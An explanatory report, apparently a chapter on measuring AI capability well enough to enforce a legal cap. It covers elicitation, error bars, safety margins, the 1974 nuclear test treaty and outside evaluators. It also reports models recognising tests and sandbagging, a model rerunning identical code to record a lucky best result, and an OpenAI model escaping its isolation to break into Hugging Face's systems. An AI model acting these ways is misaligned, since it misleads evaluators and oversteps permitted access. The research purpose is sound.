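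Another approach is to estimate how much ability remains hidden. METR (2026) describes the common practice of raising the budget until the score levels off and reporting that score. This gives no score if the curve never levels off. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain from the last doubling of the budget, convert it into points per tenfold increase, and call the curve flat if the result is below 1. A model that scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 62% with 10 million is gaining 2 ÷ log₁₀ 2, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so its curve is not flat. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, none of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual budget, which is reasonable evidence that longer runs would not help there, though a different scaffold might.

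A reader commenting on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* suggests a way to estimate hidden ability on work that is hard to check. Developers train their models heavily on tasks such as programming, which probably brings out most of what the models can do on those tasks at a given budget. Testers could assume that a model would do equally well on messier work if properly elicited. This assumption is cautious, but for screen work, where METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, the regulator would have to credit a model with a time horizon up to 100 times longer than anyone had observed.

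Testers can also look for precursors, the easier steps that a forbidden ability requires. For example, to copy itself to another computer and keep running, a system would have to obtain access to that computer, move its files there and start them. If it can't do any of these, the full ability is probably some way off, and several companies' safety policies rely on this reasoning. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this reasoning can fail. The gap between the easier steps and the full ability may be so small that a model crosses it between two rounds of tests, or a single improvement, such as a better scaffold, may bring both at once. General ability, unlike self-copying, also has no agreed list of easier steps.

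None of these replies produces a proven upper bound, but each makes a low score more informative. A model that fails after fine-tuning, with a large budget and several scaffolds, is much less likely to have the ability than one that fails a single short test. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators make developers list and justify each assumption behind their tests, and halt development where they can't. Under a cap, one assumption would have to be that nobody will soon build a much better scaffold. Few developers could prove that, so the rule's effect would depend on how much evidence the regulator required.

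### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can under the test conditions. That assumption has become less safe, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. One such response is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some tests of models' behaviour.

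*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model can notice that it is being tested without saying so. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one simulated conversation, an emotionally dependent user talked to the model over many months. The model behaved well throughout and nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool's translations described it as a scoring exercise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the company's later figures. In an audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice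 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema notes that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

There is much less evidence that models hide their abilities unprompted. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, AISI had found by December 2025 that models could sometimes underperform when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Anthropic later checked 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 taking tests of dangerous biological and cyber abilities and saw no sign that sandbagging had affected the results. The check covered only the transcripts, not the translated internal activity. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments.

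Deliberate underperformance would damage an upper bound on a model's ability more than ordinary under-elicitation does. Testers who put more resources into testing a model that isn't holding back get closer to its true ability, but a model that consistently held back would score about the same at every budget. Testers would take that plateau as a sign that they had found the model's limit. Combining many tests would not help either, because averaging cancels errors only when some scores are too high and others too low, and these would all be too low. Fine-tuning is the most promising countermeasure because it can force out a skill that testers already have examples of, but it helps least with skills that no human has.

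## Setting a limit when the measurement is uncertain

A regulator never learns a model's true ability, so it must use a score that is probably close to it to decide whether the model may run. It can mistakenly stop a system that is below the cap (a false stop), which deprives people of something harmless and useful, or license one that is above the cap (a false pass), which is what the law exists to prevent.

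### Trading one mistake for the other

The regulator can refuse a licence to any model that scores above a stop line set below the cap. Suppose the cap is 160 on an index, and repeated scores of the same model would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies. One model has a true ability of 158, which is legal, and another has a true ability of 162, which is not.

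| Stop line | Chance of stopping the legal model | Chance of passing the illegal one |
|---|---|---|
| 162 | 2% | 50% |
| 160 | 16% | 16% |
| 158 | 50% | 2% |
| 156 | 84% | 0.1% |

Lowering the line from 160 to 158 means the illegal model almost never passes, but the regulator then stops the legal one half the time. Only better measurement reduces both mistakes. If the standard deviation were 1 point, a line at 160 would produce each mistake about 2% of the time.

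The best position for the line depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false pass does R times as much harm as a false stop, the regulator minimises expected harm by refusing any model whose chance of being above the cap exceeds 1 / (1 + R). The next table uses the same bell curve and assumes that all abilities near the cap were equally likely before the test.

| Harm of a false pass, relative to a false stop | Refuse if the chance of being above the cap exceeds | Stop line |
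|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 160.0 |
| 9 times | 10% | 157.4 |
| 99 times | 1% | 155.3 |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% | 152.6 |

If measurement errors follow a bell curve, even someone who thinks a false pass is ten thousand times worse than a false fail would need to set the line only 7.4 points below the cap. But real errors can be much more lopsided. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the Chinese model Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so there is about a one-in-twenty chance that its true score is at least 14 points higher.

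A developer can also exploit random error by retesting. If each test uses fresh questions, the illegal model at 162 has a 16% chance of scoring below 160 on a single attempt and about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in four attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model doing something similar. After optimising a program's speed, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code, and recorded an unusually fast run as its new best. A licensing rule would have to count every attempt or average them.

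### How many questions a test needs

Much of the scatter comes from the limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that AI developers usually highlight the highest score without checking whether the difference could be chance. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the testers could have asked. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is then

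standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. A model that gets 60% on 100 questions has an interval from about 50% to 70%. With 1,000 questions, it narrows to between 57% and 63%. A regulator who could afford only 30 month-long tasks would learn that a model with a 50% success rate was somewhere between 32% and 68%.

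The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, which made the test about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, the error nearly doubled.

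Some of the error arises because a model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Testers can reduce this part by asking each question several times. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, this randomness causes two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error) and the choice of questions causes the rest. Asking each question four times halves the total variance, but only adding more questions can reduce the third that comes from the choice of questions.

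Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how often it picks less probable words, because this changes the model being tested. In one of Miller's examples, a true/false test, the average score rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to zero. A cap test run that way could stop a model that never performs so well for its customers.

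If a regulator defines the cap by a reference model and bans anything more capable, it can measure the difference between two models more precisely by giving both the same questions and comparing their results question by question. This largely cancels out the luck of drawing a hard or easy set. In Miller's example, it cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five, with a 5% rate of false alarms, then takes about 970 independent questions. Detecting a 1-point difference takes nine times as many, about 8,700.

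### The larger error from choosing the tests

Adding questions reduces sampling error, but the questions may still be of the wrong kind. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic named the selection of benchmarks as the greatest source of uncertainty in its capability index, the AECI. A different but equally reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. Most of the available benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which increased the error on its score.

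Anthropic drew its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars probably understate the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, because any two samples share most of their benchmarks and so give more similar results than freshly chosen sets would. For a simple average, the spread is only half as large as it should be. The error bars also don't account for kinds of ability that none of the benchmarks cover.

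Two measures of the same model can give very different results, as they did for an internal Anthropic model from the summer of 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), noted that "Model 2" was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress. But it scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guessed that the index figure was too low, because Anthropic built the model for internal use and may not have trained it in a broad range of skills. Under a cap on the index, the model would have counted as a minor update, though a cap on research ability might have stopped it.

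Wider error bars would not fix errors caused by the choice of tests, because nobody knows the full set of tests they were chosen from. A regulator can still score each model on several deliberately different collections of tests and use the highest score, or treat the gap between the highest and lowest scores as an estimate of the error.

### Deriving a safety margin

Errors in the score are only one reason to stop below the cap. A developer also needs time to halt after a test, and its next model may be much better than the trend suggests. The safety margin has to cover all three:

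safety margin = e + g × t + j

Here e is the measurement error, or how far the model's true ability could be above its score. g is the rate at which the best scores are rising, and t is the response time, from when the score arrives until development stops. j is the largest plausible jump, or how far above the trend a single new model might land. The stop line is the cap minus the margin.

Published figures give a rough illustration:

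1. In its table from around the start of 2026, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 with an upper bound of 158.4, so e is 4.4 points.
2. The best score on the same index has risen by 14 points a year. If the response takes three months, growth adds 14 × 0.25, or 3.5 points.
3. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend line, so j is 5.8.

The total is 13.7 points, nearly a year of progress at 14 points a year.

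This is only an illustration because the first two figures are in points of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the third is in points of Anthropic's AECI. Mythos Preview's jump was about five months of progress, which would be 6.0 points on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI's forecast for early December 2026 gives a similar figure, with the top of its 90% range for the next record-setting model 6.2 points above its trend line. Replacing the third figure with either of these gives a margin of about 14 points.

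If the cap were 174, the record that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026, the stop line would be 160.3. GPT-5.5 Pro crossed that line in April with a score of 161.7, so developers would have had to stop then. The margin would have lasted less than seven months instead of a year, because the best score rose faster than 14 points a year over that period.

The margin is also sensitive to its inputs.

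| Assumption changed | Error | Growth | Jump | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 13.7 |
| Epoch AI's September interval for Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| An interval as lopsided as Qwen3-Max's | 14.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 23.3 |
| A six-month response | 4.4 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 17.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro's uncertainty interval was wider around its release, when a regulator would have needed the measurement, than nine months later. Responding faster is the easiest improvement, since each month cut from the response time lets developers go about 1.2 points higher.

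Adding the three terms is the safer rule until there are more examples of large jumps, because measurement error and jump size are probably not independent. Mythos Preview was far above the trend and also hard to measure, because few benchmarks were difficult enough for it. If the two were independent, the worst measurement error and the largest jump would be unlikely to occur together, and simple addition could be too pessimistic. It would then be more usual to add their squares and take the square root, which gives about 7.3 points for the two instead of 10.2, and a total margin of 10.8.

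The formula leaves out ability that the tests failed to elicit, which can exceed all three terms. Testers can estimate the usual gain from known elicitation techniques and include it as a fourth term.

### How existing rules draw their lines

Some developers' rules already set a limit well below the level of capability that worries them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are not yet among the strongest. It lists ordinary benchmarks in question-answering, mathematics and programming, and the company sets a limit for each, conservatively below the scores of the best models of early 2024. A second list covers weapons, hacking and AI research, with limits well below the scores of human experts. METR leaves the limits blank but gives reference scores. On a test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored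 57.4%.

A model counts as safe to develop only if it is below every line, which produces many false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of exceeding each of ten lines by luck, and the ten results are independent, it has about a 40% chance of exceeding at least one. METR can accept this because crossing a line only triggers more thorough evaluations, which determine whether the company needs stronger safeguards or must halt. A capability cap could work the same way, with a cheap test and a low line first, and an expensive test only for models that cross it.

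For the more thorough stage, METR asks companies to publish two numbers for each danger. One is an early warning score, below which the company is confident that a model lacks the ability. The other is its best estimate of how a model with the ability would score. The gap between them is a safety margin, but METR doesn't say how wide it should be. Companies must repeat the evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a model has used four times as much effective computing power (adjusted for better training methods) as the last one they evaluated. In the illustration above, six months of progress between tests could raise the margin from 13.7 to 20.7 points. The computing power rule helps with the other term, because smaller steps between tests probably mean smaller jumps.

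Larger companies mostly define their capability thresholds in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, and only those of xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, and OpenAI's referred to "meaningful" assistance. Microsoft said it preferred qualitative thresholds because they leave room for judgement while understanding of these risks is still developing.

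All these thresholds concern particular dangers, and crossing one usually requires better safeguards, not a permanent stop. The laws and codes that refer to them also leave developers to define the thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use but does not set any. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define "measurable" tiers of risk based mainly on capability, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This is useful for a cap because there is always a further tier to measure the model against. But a tier can be measurable without anyone stating how large the measurement error is.

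Anthropic's experience suggests why companies avoid numbers. It used to run a set of automated AI research tasks, each with a score that it equated to a number of hours of expert work, and it could rule out a model below those scores as a substitute for researchers. By April 2026 it could no longer rule out models this way. Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small language model 52-fold, when the cutoff was 4-fold, and passed the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. Anthropic reported the results but did not use them in its decision. It concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, mainly because staff who used it every day did not find it close to replacing senior colleagues. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

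Anthropic may well have been right, since the tasks were short and easy to check, unlike research. But a legal cap could not work this way, because a numerical line does not limit anything if a regulator can set it aside once models cross it. If the regulator could not set it aside, it would have to enforce a number that experts no longer trust. A law would therefore need a procedure for replacing saturated tests before models reach the line.

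### Who has to prove what

When a model's uncertainty interval includes the cap, whether the model is legal depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the cap had been 156 at the start of 2026, when Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4. The model would have been legal if the regulator had to prove a breach but illegal if Google had to prove compliance, because its true ability could plausibly have been above or below 156. By September, the interval had narrowed to between 151.3 and 155.1, so the model would have passed under either rule.

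Scientific custom tends to favour the developer. Miller's calculation uses the standard research choices of a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing a real one. If a regulator started by assuming a model was legal and used the same figures, it would miss a breach of the size the test was designed to detect four times as often as it wrongly accused a model exactly at the cap. Someone who considers a false pass much worse than a false stop would want missed breaches to be the rarer error.

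Making the developer prove compliance also gives it a reason to pay for more tests, since narrowing the interval helps it get the licence. If the regulator had to prove a violation instead, a wide interval would protect the developer, which would gain nothing from further testing.

If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, requiring strict proof that a model is below the limit would forbid every general model, including those already in use. METR's template requires less. If a company does not have "reasonably strong evidence" that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it must apply the safeguards for that ability or halt. Before making its leading model much larger, it must also write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the next step will not cross a threshold, and get an outside party to approve it.

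Companies sometimes accept this burden voluntarily. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident whether a model passes" its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied its strong safeguards anyway. That decision is easier to accept because the company can still sell the model with safeguards. Under a cap, the same doubt would keep the model off the market, so the company would have much more reason to argue that the evidence was good enough to allow its release.

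Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview shows what such an argument could look like. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation of research is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. The measured speed-up was between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on where analysts put the bend in the trend, so the result could fall above or below the twofold threshold. Anthropic's most direct evidence that human research caused the gains came from interviews with the people who did the work, but it said this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. A developer with the burden of proof could not ask a regulator to accept such evidence without checking it.

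A workable rule would probably require more evidence from developers as their models get closer to the cap. Well below the stop line, a developer would need only routine tests. Between the stop line and the cap, it would have to show that the model was legal, to a standard set in law beforehand. For example, the upper bound on the model's estimated capability might have to fall below the cap on several agreed sets of tests.

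### The 150-kiloton limit

Governments have tried before to enforce a numerical limit on something they could not measure well. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said in 1976 they would respect the limit.

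Each country estimated the other's yields from the seismic waves they produced. Seismologists used a formula in which the magnitude of the shock rises with the logarithm of the yield:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

American scientists knew the constants for Nevada, where they had measured the yields of their own bombs. But the rock under Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the older, colder rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan registers a higher magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada. If the difference is 0.35 magnitude units and b is 0.75, the Nevada formula overstates a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35 / 0.75), about 2.9. A legal 150-kiloton test would look like a test of about 440 kilotons.

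American analysts corrected for some of this difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be. From 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the correction was too small and the tests were probably legal. Even after correction, officials described the remaining uncertainty as a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might appear to be anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. More seismic stations would have reduced the scatter in the estimates but not the error in the constant.

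The two governments settled much of the dispute by measuring the same explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists took instruments to a test in Nevada in August, and Americans took theirs to Kazakhstan in September. One American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened gave the yield without any assumption about how seismic waves travel. The two countries signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December that year, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October.

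Some of this would help an AI regulator. The seismic dispute resembles the problem of choosing AI tests, since both involve a systematic error that more data of the same kind can't remove. Two countries could copy the experiment by each testing the same model with its own methods and comparing results, which would at least show how far apart their scales are. The negotiators also allowed for error by agreeing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. The 1990 protocol let each side measure on site any test planned above 50 kilotons, a third of the limit, so that closer checks began well below it.

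The treaty's tolerance for small breaches would be harder to copy in an AI cap. A 160-kiloton test was hardly more dangerous than a 150-kiloton one, but supporters of an AI cap fear that one breach could be irreversible. A licensed model can also become more capable later, whereas a bomb's yield is fixed once it has exploded. The treaty took 14 years to reach its calibration experiment, while the safety margin worked out above covers about one year.

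The most important difference is that a kiloton is a physical unit. The cable and the seismometers measured the same quantity in different ways, so scientists could use one to correct the other. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI capability has no such unit. If two countries scored the same model at 155 and 163, neither would have a more direct measurement of general capability to show which score was more accurate.

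## Who would do the measuring, and who is improving it

American and Soviet scientists settled much of their dispute over bomb yields by taking instruments to each other's test sites. Outside the European Union, nobody has a comparable legal right to enter an AI company and measure its models. Most testing of unreleased models happens because the developer agrees to it, on terms the developer sets.

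### What an outside measurer needs

Measurers need access to models before release. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, a lab that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model bypassed the mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development. Companies may also use a model internally long before they sell it. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models stronger than any they had released.

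Evaluators also need questions that the developer has never seen. OpenAI reported in late 2024 that its model o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems. But Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, noted in a 2025 call for grant proposals that OpenAI ran the test itself and had access to the benchmark. Even when outsiders run a test, the questions usually pass through the developer's servers. A test may therefore stay secret for only one use, unless a contract or a law stops the developer from keeping the questions.

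Comparing developers requires a common set of tasks or test text. Government institutes have come closest by giving similar tests to several companies' models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured pretraining loss on their own private text. Don't Worry About the Vase calls for Google and the other leading developers to publish their loss figures too.

A measurer who wants to predict the next model's capability needs the developer's training records, including the computing power it plans to use and the results of its small trial runs. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. It shows such material to chosen evaluators instead. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects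 that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic already contains loss figures like OpenAI's, though he has no inside knowledge of it.

Evaluators must be able to report unwelcome results. Anthropic says they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That would remove the most obvious pressure, but an evaluator whose work is studying unreleased models still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that give it access.

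### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them and urged its rivals to do the same. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the process that trains them. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

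Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators.

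People in this position could check much of what a cap depends on. They could compare a training run's loss with the developer's own forecast, confirm which pretrained model a product came from, and see how hard the company tried to bring out a model's best performance. They could also test models the company never releases. But Amodei's description of the role covers safety practices and alignment, so measuring general capability would have to be added.

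Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific claims about safety and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. The same method could be used to enforce a cap, where the claim might be that a model's score plus the safety margin falls below the limit. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

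Evaluators' resources are already a concern. If Anthropic has 2,000 training environments and an evaluator needs a day to examine one, six people would need 333 working days, well over a year, to examine them all. By then the company would have replaced many of the environments.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

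The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't ask its government supervisor to leave. That may be tolerable while the purpose is to inform the public, since a company that expelled METR would attract attention. Under a cap, an evaluator's score could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market, so the company would have a much stronger reason to end the arrangement or use its power to redact too broadly. Anthropic has already kept METR from publishing most of the data behind its chart of the AECI.

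Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Another team can't easily repeat a test on a company's private model, especially if the published version has gaps.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a weaker promise made at the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the programme is a pilot for something closer to employee-level access.

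### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

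The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

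Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. In both accounts, OpenAI's own policies determined what its staff could tell an outside evaluator and how. A law that relied on outside measurement would need to set those rules itself, for example by protecting any employee who gives the official measurer accurate information about a model. It would also have to require the measurer to keep what it learns confidential, because companies have legitimate secrets, including some that would help a thief or a hostile state.

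OpenAI signed its agreement with METR less than six weeks after the dismissals. Embedded staff can look up many facts themselves, but they can't search thousands of projects and will often need an employee to tell them where to look.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title does not refer specifically to superintelligence.

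The accord is two pages long and has four main provisions, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
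- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them.

The provisions require companies to monitor capabilities but do not specify how to measure them or what level is too high. An auditor could confirm that a company's tests ran as planned even if they were the wrong tests. Auditors at two companies could both approve even if the companies' scores could not be compared.

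The accord creates no new legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models". Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

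The most useful provision for measurement in the voluntary White House AI safety accord may be the promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Altman thinks that discussing perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposed in November, could further this goal. If the companies agreed on a test text and a unit, they would solve much of the comparability problem without a law, but they would also be choosing the scale for any later limit on themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the White House has considered an AI safety committee of ten people, which is a small group to supervise the work.

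### What governments can demand

| Body | Can it demand access to a model? | Examples of its work on measurement |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No, it relies on agreements with developers | Pre-release tests, comparisons of Chinese and American models |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | No | Free testing software, studies of larger testing budgets |
| EU AI Office, with the Joint Research Centre | Yes, under the AI Act | Code of practice, a review of benchmarks' weaknesses |
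| International network of institutes | No | Joint tests of the same model |

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. When it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, using biology and hacking benchmarks and some of METR's tasks. In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had helped build. That was a small version of the common secret test a cap would need, but the models were already on sale.

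An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

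The US government can evidently stop a model without an agreed measure of the model's ability. It has published too little for developers to know in advance what would lead it to do so, or for anyone else to check the error in the tests behind the decision. Thirty days before release is also too late to enforce a cap on building a model, because training has usually ended by then.

AISI probably has the strongest record of published measurement work among these bodies. Its researchers showed how much scores rise when testers allow a model more tokens and more attempts, and it gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Two teams that use the same code are less likely to get different scores by accident. But Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, points out in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that AISI evaluates companies' models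 only on a voluntary basis. Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states for a global ban.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company that refuses. The act also puts stricter duties on companies whose models have "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. This definition would not work as a cap, because the standard rises whenever the best models improve.

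Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, reviewed about 100 studies of flaws in AI benchmarks (Eriksson et al., 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). They found problems with the tests themselves, such as contaminated data and unclear purposes, and with the incentives around them. The review can help a regulator choose among tests, but it doesn't supply a better one.

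The international network grew out of a 2024 summit in Seoul, where governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would share information about evaluating capabilities. That November, several of the institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn whether they could reproduce one another's results. This resembles the exchange that helped settle the nuclear dispute, except that anyone can download Llama, so no institute had to persuade a company or a rival state to give it access. China was not a founding member, although a global cap would have to cover its developers.

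The EU has the power to demand access but has published little measurement of its own, while AISI and METR have measurement skills but lack that power. A regulator enforcing a cap would need both the power and the skills.

### Research groups

Most of the methods a regulator might use come from outside government. The table lists the question each group works on and which requirement of a cap its work mainly helps meet.

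| Group | Question | Demand it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| METR | How long a task can a system finish alone? | Tracking the ability that matters |
| Epoch AI | How do different companies' models compare on one index? | One scale for all developers |
| AISI | How much more can a model do with a larger budget? | Known error |
| Hernández-Orallo, Zhou and other psychometrics researchers | Which abilities does a task require, and how much of each does a model have? | Tracking the ability that matters |
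| OpenAI and Anthropic | How does loss fall as training improves, and what does it predict? | Warning before training ends |
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers and testers? | Resistance to gaming |

Several groups help with more than one requirement. Epoch AI and METR publish error bars, which show how uncertain their measurements are, and trends, which help with forecasting. The psychometrics researchers' fixed rubrics could put future models on the same scale as current ones.

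METR does a large share of this work. It runs the best-known measure of task length, analysed OpenAI's loss figures and has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A team that saw both companies' internal data could in principle measure their models on the same text, though confidentiality terms would probably limit what it could publish. Relying on one small non-profit is risky, because losing access or finding a flaw in its methods would affect several sources of evidence at once.

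### The grant call

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) headed its 2025 call "Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play". That role was to support "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises, for instance, to pause if its model reaches a stated ability. A cap needs even better measurement because it has legal force and covers general ability.

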